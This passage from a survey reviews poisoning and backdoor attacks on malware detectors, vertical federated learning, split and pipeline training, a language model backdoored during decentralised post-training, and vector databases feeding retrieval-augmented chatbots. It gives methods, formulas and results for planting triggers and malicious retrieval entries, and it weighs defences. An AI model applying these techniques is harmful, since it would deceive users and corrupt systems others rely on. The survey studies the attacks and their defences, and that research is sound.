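It does not show that real programs could carry these triggers. An attacker who can change a feature may still be unable to give it every value in every program, as the fixed file size showed. Overwriting 17 numbers also leaves the other 2,364 unchanged, whereas padding a real file or adding web addresses to it would change its byte histogram. The success rates also cover all the malware that the clean detector catches, as if every program could take the trigger and still work. If only 47 in 100 could,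 as in Severi and colleagues' sandbox test, the trigger would protect fewer than half of the programs even at a 99 percent success rate. The attacker also has to know a lot, because the values and the SHAP contributions both come from the victim's training data.

The attack's success depends heavily on the malware-like programs, but nobody has checked whether these programs can carry the trigger, or whether antivirus engines would still label them benign afterwards. Severi and colleagues altered programs that kept their labels, but they had picked those programs at random.

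### Testing labels on real files

*RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on labels. Its attack makes benign programs resemble malware and then adds a trigger. It targets neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, so there are no hand-designed features to match. The attacker changes parts of the file that don't affect how it runs, checks the detector's score, and keeps the changes that make the file look more malicious. Every candidate is a real file, so the attacker never has to find a program for a chosen vector.

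Xin and colleagues made poisoned files with two methods and sent 100 from each to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. The target detector gave both sets an average malware score of about 0.85 out of 1. Five or more engines flagged only 1 percent of the files as malware when the search started from random bytes, but 97 percent when it started from pieces of actual malware. A program that looks like malware to one detector may therefore keep or lose its benign label, depending on what causes the resemblance.

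The attack's success depended on the detector. At 1 percent poisoning, one version raised average success against a network called MalConv from 5.46 percent, with the trigger alone, to 72.99 percent. Against a later design, MalConvGCG, it raised success only from 9.59 to 13.66 percent. The attacker also needs the detector's exact scores, and the search tries 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or about 1,000 queries per program. A company that returns only a verdict, or limits queries, would make this much harder.

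Xin and colleagues checked that 1,000 poisoned files from each method still had a valid structure. They did not run the files, reasoning that their changes preserve a program's behaviour by design. Severi and colleagues' tool was also meant to preserve behaviour, yet more than a third of the malware it altered no longer acted maliciously in the sandbox. The two tools make different changes, so Xin and colleagues' files may well work, but a structural check can't confirm it.

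### Support for both sides

People who consider feature-space poisoning unrealistic can point out that the security company computes the features. An outsider cannot submit the 2,381 feature values directly, and most of them are hard to control through a file. When Severi and colleagues limited the attack to features they could alter, its success against LightGBM fell by more than half, and only 47 of 100 malicious programs carried the trigger and still behaved maliciously in the sandbox.

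Those who take the threat seriously can reply that an attacker only needs to submit files, not feature values. Threat feeds accept files from anyone, the attack works even when those files are labeled correctly, and several teams have built files or collected real code that gives an attacker much of the power shown in feature-level experiments. It is more plausible that an attacker has this kind of access than the access needed to alter stored surveillance footage.

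The evidence does not support subtracting a fixed amount from feature-level results to estimate how an attack would perform with real files. When limited to features that an attacker could produce, Jigsaw Puzzle lost 3.4 points for one malware family, while Severi and colleagues' combined trigger lost 83 points on LightGBM. The loss depends on the file format, the tool, the trigger and the malware, and researchers can measure it only by building the files and running them.

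## Vertical federated learning: partners who send embeddings

A partner in vertical federated learning routinely sends feature vectors, unlike someone who submits files to a threat feed. The hard part for a dishonest partner is knowing which vectors would help an attack.

### An insurer and two partners

Zhao and colleagues use the example of an insurance company that wants to predict each applicant's risk. The insurer has labels for existing customers but little data about their health. A maker of wearable fitness devices and a healthcare centre have that data, but privacy law prevents them from sharing it in raw form.

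The three organisations first work out which customers they have in common, using a cryptographic method that does not reveal the others. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The insurer picks a batch of customers and sends their ID numbers to both partners.
2. Each partner i runs its own data about those customers, x_i, through its own encoder and sends back the embeddings, e_i = f_i(x_i).
3. The insurer joins the partners' embeddings end to end. Its head makes a prediction from them, compares the prediction with the true label, and updates its own weights.
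4. The insurer sends each partner the gradient g_i = ∂L/∂e_i, which shows how a small change to each number in the embedding would change the loss L. The partner uses it to update its encoder.

The encoders therefore train together with the head, although the insurer never sees the raw data and the partners never see the labels.

The partners also take part in every prediction. In the more familiar form of federated learning, each participant gets a copy of the finished model and can use it alone. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) explains that in the vertical form each organisation has only its own piece of the model. When somebody applies for insurance, the insurer has to send the applicant's ID to both partners and wait for two new embeddings before the head can make a prediction.

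A dishonest partner does not need inversion, because the insurer has no raw data to check the embeddings against. The partner also controls the encoder and could build one that outputs almost anything. The insurer sets the vector's length and can reject strange values, but it cannot work out what the correct embedding would have been.

### Planting a backdoor without seeing the labels

The main obstacle is that the insurer keeps the labels. If the wearable company adds a trigger to the embeddings of randomly chosen customers, some will be labeled "low risk" and others "high risk", so the head learns that the trigger is unrelated to risk. To link the trigger to "low risk", the company has to add it mainly to the embeddings of low-risk customers, and it does not know who they are.

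Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, found a way to work this out from the gradients. Their attacker starts with one customer that it knows to be in the target class. It sends customer i's real embedding and notes the size of the gradient that comes back. The next time customer i comes up, it sends the known customer's embedding instead. If customer i is also in the target class, the swap barely affects the prediction, so the loss and the gradient stay small. If not, both should rise sharply. The attacker concludes that customer i is in the target class if

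‖ĝ_i‖ / ‖g_i‖ ≤ θ and ‖g_i‖ ≤ μ

where g_i is the gradient before the swap, ĝ_i is the gradient after it, and θ and μ are thresholds. If θ is 2 and μ is 0.5, for example, a customer whose gradient grows from 0.1 to 0.15 passes the test, while one whose gradient grows from 0.1 to 3 fails.

Too many swaps would disturb training and might attract attention, so the attacker trains a small classifier to pick likely candidates and swaps only 14 of the 128 embeddings in each CIFAR-10 batch. It also varies the embeddings it swaps in, because the insurer might notice identical ones.

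The attacker then adds a trigger to the embeddings of customers it believes are in the target class:

e′ = e + M ⊗ (βΔ)

M is a mask selecting the entries that vary most between customers, Δ is the repeating pattern +δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, and β sets the strength. The size δ is the average standard deviation of the selected entries, so at the default β of 0.4 the trigger moves each one by less than half its usual spread. Bai and colleagues chose the most variable entries because a change there is harder to notice. During training, they randomly leave out parts of the trigger and vary its strength so that the head doesn't depend on an exact copy. At prediction time, the attacker can add the full trigger to any customer's embedding.

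Bai and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets, usually with two partners who each held half of the features. With a trigger on 1 percent of the attacker's embeddings, the average success rate was above 90 percent. On CIFAR-10, where each partner held half of every picture, it was 98.68 percent. The attacker needed a well-designed trigger as well as write access, since a simpler one that overwrote some entries with a fixed pattern succeeded only 23.66 percent of the time. The attack weakened as the attacker's share of the head's input shrank. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 98.57 percent of the time with four partners, 65.59 percent with eight and 23.57 percent with sixteen.

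A partner can also put the trigger in its raw data, and its encoder then carries the trigger into the embedding. Bai and colleagues found this worked about as well. Small triggers in the data succeeded more than 98 percent of the time on five of the six datasets, and the sixth needed a much larger trigger.

The attack in *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) relies entirely on altered raw data. The attacker uses a small set of labelled examples, 40 for CIFAR-10, to train a classifier that guesses the other labels from the embeddings. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, such as airplanes and automobiles, and puts a 5 × 5 pixel patch on its half of some airplane pictures. It then alters some automobile pictures until their embeddings are close to those of the patched airplanes.

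This attack is feature collision on one partner's share of the data, with the patched airplanes in place of a single target image. When the attacker altered 10 percent of the target class, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time, and the model's overall accuracy fell from 81 to 77 percent. At 1 percent, the attack succeeded 61 percent of the time with no loss of accuracy.

These attacks all depend on knowing some labels. In *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected that inferring labels takes a lot of extra information that attackers rarely have in practice. The attack in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, by Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), does not use the server's gradients. Several compromised partners share their data, infer labels locally and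 vote on which examples to poison, but they also start with some examples whose labels they know.

### Nine attacks under the same conditions

In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published BVBench, a benchmark with nine attacks, eight defences and six datasets. Earlier studies had relied heavily on CIFAR-10, cutting each picture into pieces for the partners. Companies don't come to hold different data about the same people in this way. BVBench keeps CIFAR-10 for comparison and adds five datasets whose features divide naturally between sources: satellite images (Satellite), movement data (KUHAR), heart recordings (PTB-XL), vehicle data (Vehicle) and web images (NUSWIDE). They involve 2 to 16 partners. BVBench tests every attack under the same training settings, rather than those its inventors chose.

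Zhao and colleagues calculate the success rate by finding, for each true class, the share of triggered examples that the model assigns to the target class, and then averaging these shares. The average includes the target class itself, so even a useless trigger scores above zero. Because the model always picks exactly one class, a trigger with no effect should succeed about once in C times if each of C classes serves as the target in turn. The bottom row of the table shows this baseline, and all success rates are in percent. Two different attacks are named BadVFL, and the one without an asterisk is by Naseri and colleagues.

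| Attack | Trigger added to | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | Embedding | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | Embedding | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | Embedding | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| VILLAIN | Embedding | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |
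| BadVFL* | Input | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| LFBA | Input | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BAEVFL | Input | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| BadVFL | Input | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| Trigger with no effect | – | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

Naseri and colleagues' attack does little better than an ineffective trigger on any dataset, and sometimes does worse. Several other attacks work well on Vehicle and NUSWIDE but have almost no effect on KUHAR. Zhao and colleagues report that the success rate of BadVFL* varied by 92.39 points between datasets. Almost half of that gap arises because NUSWIDE has two classes and KUHAR has 18, so even an ineffective trigger succeeds more often on NUSWIDE.

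They conclude that no attack is strong on every dataset. BackSplitVFL comes close, with a success rate of at least 72 percent on all six. But it needs several labelled examples of the target class, and on Satellite it reduced the model's score on ordinary examples from 66.76 to 57.24.

VILLAIN's results are harder to interpret. With two partners, its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.68 percent in the original study, but in BVBench it was no better than that of a trigger with no effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier studies testing each attack in conditions that suited it. But they mostly kept the attacks' original settings while changing the networks. For instance, the attacker's embeddings had 512 numbers in BVBench and 64 in the original study, so a trigger tuned for one might not suit the other.

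In *Is the Trigger Essential?*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) got a success rate of 7.85 percent for VILLAIN with four partners on CIFAR-10, compared with the 98.57 percent that Bai and colleagues had reported. With only two partners, they found that trigger-based attacks did work. VILLAIN therefore seems fragile, but its complete failure in BVBench may partly reflect that benchmark's settings. An attacker could try to adjust the trigger to suit the system, but without labels it would struggle to tell whether the changes had helped.

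Some attacks were also unstable. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero from one pass through the training data to the next, then returned to 100 percent two passes later. A partner doesn't decide when training stops, so the success of such an attack depends partly on luck. Other attacks needed very accurate labels. On Vehicle, making a fifth of LFBA's labels less reliable could reduce its success rate by more than 25 percentage points. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels.

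### Embedding triggers and input triggers

On Satellite, four of the five attacks that add triggers to embeddings, all but VILLAIN, did better than all four that add them to raw data. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with different numbers of partners, so that the attacker supplied between half and a sixteenth of the head's input, and embedding triggers still generally did better. This is likely because the encoder weakens a trigger in the raw data before it reaches the head.

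Embedding attacks do not have this advantage on every dataset. On PTB-XL, two input attacks outperformed every embedding attack except BackSplitVFL, and on Vehicle and NUSWIDE, input attacks were among the strongest. Writing embeddings directly helps an attacker, but a partner can often do a lot of damage by altering its own data.

The gap between altering inputs and injecting features was much wider for frozen image encoders. This is probably partly because a partner's raw data doesn't have to look normal, since nobody else sees it. The partner also trains its own encoder and can make it respond strongly to the trigger.

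### Effective attacks stand out

Zhao and colleagues also measured how easily the insurer could notice an attack. They take the largest entry in an embedding, ignoring its sign, and compare it with the largest entries in the training embeddings from the same partner:

S = min(1, 2(1 − F(r)))

Here r is the embedding's largest entry, and F(r) is the share of training embeddings whose largest entry is no greater than r. An embedding of median size or smaller scores 1, and one larger than 99 percent of the training embeddings scores 0.02.

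They then measured how well this score separates attacked embeddings from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was close to 1 for attacks that worked well and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. The insurer doesn't need to know an applicant's true class to use the score, because the version without labels agreed closely with the version that uses them.

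Earlier attempts at stealth did not help much. BackSplitVFL caps the size of its triggered embeddings at that of the largest clean one. But the largest of many thousands of clean embeddings is very unusual, so an insurer that checks every embedding above the 99th percentile in size would catch them.

These attacks were not designed to evade this score. An attacker who expected it could keep every entry within the normal range and spread the trigger over more entries. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether such a trigger would still work. The frozen-encoder experiments give some reason to worry, because the injected features did severe damage even though they were only slightly larger than normal ones. But the attacker in those experiments supplied the whole feature vector, whereas a partner supplies only part of the head's input.

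### The defences have the same problem

Zhao and colleagues are just as critical of the defences. Of the eight, the four designed specifically for vertical federated learning all need clean reference embeddings, which the insurer must know to be honest. But every embedding comes from a partner, and the insurer has no raw data from which to compute its own. An insurer that already knew which partners were honest would have little need for the defence. Some of these methods also assume that the insurer knows how many attackers there are or which classes they are targeting. Zhao and colleagues conclude that none of the four is practical without such knowledge.

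The other four are general techniques that need no reference set. They remove parts of the gradients, add noise to them, rescale the embeddings, or randomly drop some embedding entries.

A useful defence has to leave ordinary predictions alone, stop the trigger from working, and produce correct predictions for attacked examples. The last requirement matters because an insurer gains little if a defence changes a wrong "low risk" prediction into a different wrong prediction. The table shows results on Vehicle, averaged over all attacks and target classes. The scores for ordinary and attacked examples are macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight.

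| Defence | Score on ordinary examples | Attack success rate (%) | Score on attacked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.70 | 73.68 | 35.66 |
| VFLIP | 22.44 | 33.62 | 21.30 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.52 | 29.03 | 31.79 |
| UBD | 83.13 | 72.05 | 31.56 |
| GBD | 81.10 | 37.61 | 32.06 |
| Gradient pruning | 84.69 | 67.31 | 39.68 |
| Gradient noise | 82.71 | 57.22 | 53.69 |
| Embedding normalisation | 84.66 | 73.75 | 42.50 |
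| Embedding dropout | 84.57 | 75.41 | 41.99 |

GBD brings the attacks' success rate close to the 33 percent that a useless trigger would score and lowers the score on ordinary examples by fewer than three points, but the model still gets most of the attacked examples wrong. Gradient noise recovers the most correct answers here, but on PTB-XL it cut the score on ordinary examples from 41.86 to 14.24. On KUHAR, VFLIP reduced the attacks' average success rate from 20.48 to 6.18 percent, but it also reduced the score on ordinary examples from 62.81 to 0.31.

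A defence can also protect some classes while making others more vulnerable. On Satellite, VFLIP cut the attack's success rate to below 10 percent for three of the four target classes, but raised it for the most common one. When two attackers worked towards the same target, most defences made little difference.

Encryption does not solve the problem either. Companies can encrypt embeddings and gradients so that partners learn less about one another's data, but Liu, Kang and colleagues point out that this does not change the results of the calculation. An embedding that contains a trigger still contains it after encryption.

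An insurer that identifies a dishonest partner can't just remove it, because the head requires an embedding from every partner. The insurer would usually have to rebuild the system from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues measure an attack's stealth with a score that could also be the start of a more practical defence, though they did not test it as one. Bai and colleagues had argued that an insurer can't find a dishonest partner by looking for outliers, because the partners' embeddings describe different things and are bound to differ. The score avoids this problem by comparing each partner with its own past. It also doesn't require a certified clean set, although a dishonest partner could distort the comparison by sending large embeddings throughout training.

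### Would a partner know nothing about the task?

The conclusion that no existing attack is feasible depends on how Zhao and colleagues define a realistic attacker. Their attacker knows nothing about the task or its classes, and does not know the label of even one customer. All nine attacks need at least some of this knowledge, so none counts as feasible. The success rates in the BVBench table come from experiments that gave the attacker the missing information.

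Zhao and colleagues justify the definition by saying that the insurer has no obligation to describe the task. But a partner could learn about it in other ways. In the protocol they describe, the parties first negotiate payment and agree on the design of the models. The wearable company would presumably know it was dealing with an insurer, and might notice that requests arrive when people apply for cover. European data protection law allows companies to use personal data only for specified purposes, so the company would probably have to know the purpose before agreeing to take part.

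The company could know the model's purpose without knowing any labels. But VILLAIN needs only one labelled example, and an employee who wears the company's device and has been accepted for insurance might be one. Finding an example would be harder if the insurer sorted people into several risk bands and never told them which they were in.

A partner might also learn from the system's responses. Bai and colleagues say the server may return its predictions to users, which would let the attacker check whether the backdoor works, but they note that partners may not receive these predictions. An applicant would eventually find out whether the insurer had accepted their application.

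Zhao and colleagues also rely on responses, in a procedure they recommend for future research on practical attacks. The partner sorts customers into clusters without knowing what the clusters mean and plants a different trigger for each. Once the system is in service, the partner sends triggered embeddings and watches the responses to learn which trigger leads to which outcome. So even on Zhao and colleagues' account, secrecy about the task might only delay an attack.

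Nobody has yet shown that this procedure works, and the early evidence is discouraging. When BackSplitVFL planted triggers for all the Satellite classes at once, the attack succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others.

The strict definition is useful for showing how much earlier studies assumed. But it seems too strict for the insurance example, where a partner could easily guess the task and might find one or two labelled examples. An insurer that relied on this definition would be safe only while the task stayed secret.

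### The triggerless attack

In February 2026, Liu, Lou and colleagues described an attack that leaves training alone. The partner follows the rules until the system is in use, and keeps a record of the embeddings its encoder produced. These form clusters, because the encoder has learned to separate the classes. The partner uses one labelled example of each class to work out which cluster is which, then finds the centre of the target class, ē_t. When it wants to change a prediction, it sends

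e′ = ηē_t + noise

in place of the real embedding. The factor η makes the false embedding large enough to outweigh the honest ones. Liu, Lou and colleagues recommend a value slightly above the number of honest partners for each dishonest one, so just over 3 if there are three honest partners and one attacker. At more than about twice that ratio, the attack usually became much less effective. The noise makes the false embeddings differ from one another, and a moderate amount also raised the success rate.

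Although they call it a backdoor, this attack is closer to submitting false data at prediction time. The training data isn't poisoned, and the model never learns to link a trigger to an output. The wearable company could do something similar without altering an embedding, by running a healthy customer's data through its encoder and sending the result as the applicant's. The main advantage of writing the embedding directly is that the company can make its own contribution count for more.

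With four partners, the attack succeeded 93.97 percent of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 85.08 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. None of the three trigger-based attacks tested for comparison succeeded more than 10 percent of the time on either dataset. With 32 partners on CINIC-10, a larger collection of small photographs, the attack still succeeded 54.25 percent of the time. The attacking partner did not need to infer labels accurately, and on CIFAR-10 it got only about a fifth of them right.

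Defences designed to detect poisoned training data had little effect because the attack does not use any. Liu, Lou and colleagues therefore designed a defence for the prediction stage. The insurer records the length of the longest embedding each partner sent late in training, and replaces any later embedding that is longer. This cut the attack's success rate to 0.08 percent on MNIST, but only to 36.47 percent on CIFAR-10 and 62.78 percent on CINIC-10, where honest embeddings vary more. A lower limit would probably catch more false embeddings but also replace more honest ones.

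The attacker doesn't meet Zhao and colleagues' definition of a realistic one, because the attack needs a labelled example of every class, which is more than VILLAIN needs. Liu, Lou and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that the parties have a common training goal and usually exchange a few examples before they start, and that an attacker might buy labelled data or find it in public. Zhao and colleagues say the active party doesn't have to share anything about the task. The two groups disagree about how companies behave, and neither presents evidence from actual contracts.

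The attack also depends on the partner having useful data, because a partner whose data hardly affects the prediction can't change it much by sending poisoned embeddings. When the partner's encoder learned much more slowly than the others', the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.51 percent.

### Where companies use it

Companies use vertical federated learning. Liu, Kang and colleagues report that WeBank, a Chinese bank, worked with an invoice agency to build financial risk models for its business customers. Bai and colleagues mention credit evaluation, in which a bank adds data from online shops or phone companies, and advertising, in which an advertiser uses social media data.

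The WeBank case does not fit the strict definition well. An agency that supplies invoice data to a bank could easily guess that the bank is assessing borrowers, and might learn through its ordinary business which of them had received loans. The small number of partners also favours the attacker, since Naseri and colleagues say that two seems to be the most common number.

Other facts suggest that these attacks are less realistic. The partners are usually established organisations from different industries, with contracts and reputations to protect. Liu, Kang and colleagues note that they also have more reason to collaborate than compete. Many systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. Partners in these systems exchange information about how to divide the data, not embeddings, so the attacks described here don't carry over directly. BVBench covers only neural networks, and its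 experiments, like those in the attack papers, use research datasets rather than a company's working system.

### Split learning and pipeline-parallel training

Split learning also passes internal representations between organisations. A client holds the data and the first layers of a network, and a server holds the remaining layers. *Chronic Poisoning*, published in 2024, considers a dishonest server that can't see the training data or the client's model, so it can't poison them in the usual way. But the server sends the gradients that the client uses to update its layers, and it manipulates the client's encoder through these gradients, without submitting any feature vectors.

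Pipeline-parallel training divides the layers of a large model among several machines, or workers, which in a decentralised project may have different owners. Each worker receives activations, the numbers computed by the previous layers, and passes its own results to the next worker. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), workers in current systems accept activations and gradients without checking them, so one dishonest worker can directly corrupt the work of others. *SENTINEL* proposes routing both through trusted verifier machines between the stages, which look for suspicious values and exclude the workers responsible. The researchers tested this on 128 machines in different places.

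*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor planted by the owner of one intermediate stage of a language model, who controlled neither the dataset nor the rest of the model. A trigger word in the prompt reduced the model's alignment rate from 80 percent to 6 percent, and the backdoor still worked in 60 percent of cases after further safety training. Because the attacker owns some of the model's layers, this is closer to model poisoning than to feature injection. As in the insurance example, though, the attacker doesn't need to break in, because the other participants have given it control of part of the model.

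## Vector databases and shared embedding datasets

In vertical federated learning, a model trains on the embeddings a partner sends. An attacker who plants embeddings in a vector database can change what people read even though no model trains on them.

### How a vector database answers a question

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers from a million passages of help text. An embedding model, or text encoder, turns each passage into a vector of perhaps 768 numbers, called an embedding. The company loads these vectors into a database, which stores each one alongside a human-readable version of the data it came from, according to Legit Security's *The Risks Lurking in Publicly Exposed GenAI Development Services*.

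When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector q. The database looks for the stored vectors v that point in the most similar direction, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The database returns the passages that go with the nearest vectors, often the top 10, and a language model writes an answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

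Poisoning a vector database doesn't train a model, so the effect ends when the planted entries are deleted. The search compares the query's vector with the stored vectors and never checks whether a stored vector matches its text. An attacker who can write both can therefore pair a passage containing a phishing link with a vector that the embedding model would never have given it.

### Why the centre is close to everything

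An attacker usually doesn't know what people will ask, so the Black-Hole attack, which Li and colleagues described in April 2026, places vectors near the average of the stored ones.

Suppose the stored vectors have average c, and their variances in all dimensions add up to m. The squared distance from a stored vector to c is then about m on average. The squared distance between two stored vectors is about 2m on average, because both vary independently around c. A stored vector is therefore closer to c than to a typical other stored vector.

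That isn't enough for a search to return the centre, because the database returns only the nearest vectors. In 10 dimensions distances vary a lot, so among many vectors some will be closer than the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, the squared distance between two vectors averages 2,000 and rarely differs from that by more than a few hundred. The squared distance to the centre is only about 1,000, so the centre is usually closer than any of 100,000 other vectors. In simulations by Li and colleagues, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions, but with 1,000 dimensions the probability reached 1.

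By the same arithmetic, if nearly every stored vector is about the same distance from the centre c, hardly any are close to it, so a vector planted there has few others nearby that could be the nearest neighbour instead. Researchers call a vector that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many others a hub, and they call the tendency for hubs to appear hubness.

Li and colleagues proved a version of this for normally distributed vectors. Their theorem gives a condition under which the centre is closer to a given stored vector than any of the others are, with probability at least 1 − δ. In simplified form, the condition is

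d_eff ≳ log(n/δ) and r ≳ log(1/δ)

Here n is the number of stored vectors, and d_eff, the effective dimension, measures how many dimensions carry a substantial share of the variation. The effective rank r is the total variance divided by the variance in the most variable direction. The vectors must vary in enough directions relative to n, and no one direction may dominate.

The exact condition is stricter than the simplified one. A million vectors that vary equally in every direction need about 510 dimensions to guarantee a 99 percent probability, and 100 such vectors need about 310. Real embeddings vary less evenly, so many may fail the condition. The centre can still be a hub when they do, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

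Most databases compare vectors by direction instead of distance, and the centre has a similar advantage under that measure. If stored vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.25 to one another, their average similarity to the central direction is the square root of that, 0.5. Li and colleagues measured gaps of 0.23 to 0.24 between these two averages in embeddings from three real models.

### Thousands of centres instead of one

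Embeddings of real text form separate clusters by topic, such as tax and football, so a tax passage is usually much closer to a question about tax than the average of all the vectors is. When Li and colleagues put all their malicious vectors at one global centre, increasing the size of the database by 1 percent, about 30 percent of top-10 results were malicious.

They then grouped the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters with k-means, a standard method that also computes each cluster's centre (the average of its vectors), and planted vectors near every centre. Each planted vector now had to outrank only the vectors near it. In a separate test with clusters of about 100 vectors, the local centre was the nearest neighbour by cosine similarity at least 74 percent of the time, however large the database was. With a single centre, the advantage had faded as the database grew.

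Li and colleagues report that malicious entries made up roughly 80 percent of top-10 results under the clustered attack, but their detailed figures come near that on only one of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of top-10 results that were malicious, followed by the percentage of queries with at least one malicious result. Contriever, BGE and GTE are embedding models.

| Dataset | Contriever | BGE | GTE |
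|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 / 93.4 | 72.7 / 94.4 | 68.1 / 90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52.9 / 72.6 | 57.9 / 80.3 | 47.2 / 69.9 |
| MSMARCO | 54.9 / 72.1 | 29.6 / 46.2 | 30.5 / 48.1 |

These figures are for exact search. Large databases often use faster, approximate methods, and the three that Li and colleagues tested gave similar results. The attack was weaker for queries with several close legitimate matches, since those passages compete with the planted ones. It was much weaker on older kinds of vectors with about 100 dimensions, where it took 11 to 26 percent of the top 10.

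A poisoning rate of 1 percent means 10,000 malicious entries in a database of a million, and about 90,000 in MSMARCO, which has about 9 million passages. At 0.1 percent, or 1,000 entries per million, the malicious share of the top 10 with Contriever fell to 41 percent on HotpotQA, 17 percent on Natural Questions and 15 percent on MSMARCO. An attacker with direct write access could add 10,000 rows with a short script, but this would be harder for an attacker who has to upload documents through a website.

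Li and colleagues also poisoned the database behind LongRAG, a question-answering system. They scored its answers by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answer.

| Question set | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 |
| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 |

Many such systems retrieve extra passages and rerank them before answering. The attack's success rate stayed above 80 percent even with the largest number of candidates tested. The F1 scores show that the system gave fewer correct answers, but they don't measure how often it repeated what the attacker had planted, which would matter more to someone spreading a particular falsehood.

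### Four ways in

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of attacker and present the attack as practical for all of them, but the access each one needs deserves a closer look.

The results in the first table assume an attacker with a full export, who can read every stored vector and calculate the cluster averages exactly. This attacker can also write to the database, and could do plenty of harm by editing or deleting passages. But planted vectors can affect more questions, because an edited passage affects only the questions that already retrieved it.

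A partial export weakens the attack more on some datasets than on others. With a tenth of the stored vectors, the attacker filled 61.9 percent of the top 10 results on HotpotQA, most of the share achieved with a full export. The attacker filled 26.4 percent on Natural Questions, about half the share achieved with a full export, and 19.3 percent on MSMARCO, about a third.

The surrogate attack requires no stored vectors. The attacker collects questions from public datasets, runs them through the victim's embedding model, and plants vectors at the averages of the resulting clusters. This works because questions tend to be worded alike, so their embeddings gather in similar regions whatever the topic, often some way from the documents. The planted vectors took more than 30 percent of the top 10 results on 10 of 14 datasets, and 98.3 percent on Climate-FEVER, a set of climate claims. On six datasets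 the surrogate attack did better than the attack with a full export. On HotpotQA, for instance, it took 93.4 percent, compared with 77.0 percent for the full-export attack, presumably because vectors placed among questions are closer to new questions than vectors placed among documents.

It worked poorly on the other four datasets, where query and document embeddings were almost indistinguishable. One of these is Quora, whose documents are also questions.

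The surrogate attack, which Li and colleagues say dramatically lowers the practical barrier, makes good vectors easier to calculate, but the attacker still has to write them into the victim's database. Many applications accept documents from users and embed the text themselves, so an outsider who uploads a document cannot choose its vector. Writing vectors directly requires a stolen password, an insider or a badly configured server.

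An attacker can poison a public dataset without access to the victim. They can download a dataset with precomputed embeddings from a site such as Hugging Face, calculate the cluster averages without running any model, add malicious entries and upload the altered copy. Li and colleagues tried this on three real datasets.

| Dataset | Malicious share of top 10 | Queries affected |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (descriptions of people, places and things) | 71.1% | 93.7% |
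| Emoji descriptions | 75.5% | 98.7% |
| Wikipedia articles in Czech | 72.4% | 94.1% |

The attacker then has to wait for someone to adopt the altered copy. The victim must choose it over the original, load its vectors without recalculating them, and use the matching embedding model for queries. Li and colleagues don't estimate how many people would use a stranger's copy. An attacker who builds a useful new dataset, poisoned from the start, would have no original to compete with. This is the most realistic of the four attackers because the victim chooses to load the vectors.

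### Poisoning with text alone

An attacker who can only submit text has to find words that produce a useful embedding. Lu and colleagues found that the equivalent step for photographs was so restrictive that it eliminated most of the damage. This step seems to be much less restrictive for text.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, presented at a security conference in 2025, tested this on nine embedding models and the 8.8 million passages of MSMARCO. Their attacker has the model's weights and a sample of the questions people might ask, but can't read the database. Each malicious passage p starts with the message that the attacker wants to spread. The attacker then adds about 100 tokens, chosen to maximise

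((1/|Q|) Σ_q E(q)) · E(p)

where Q is the sample of questions and E is the embedding model. The part in brackets is the average of the question embeddings, so this attacker also aims at a centre. To choose the words, the attacker starts with arbitrary text and uses gradients to estimate which substitutions would help. They test the best candidates, keep the ones that work, and repeat. The method is called GASLITE.

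Success depended on how varied the target questions were. When the attacker knew the exact question, the attacker's passage ranked first every time on all nine models. When the attacker targeted a topic, such as Harry Potter, 10 passages (about one per million) were enough to reach the top 10 for more than half of unseen questions on six of the nine models. When the questions could be about anything, 100 passages reached the top 10 for only 5 to 20 percent of questions on most models.

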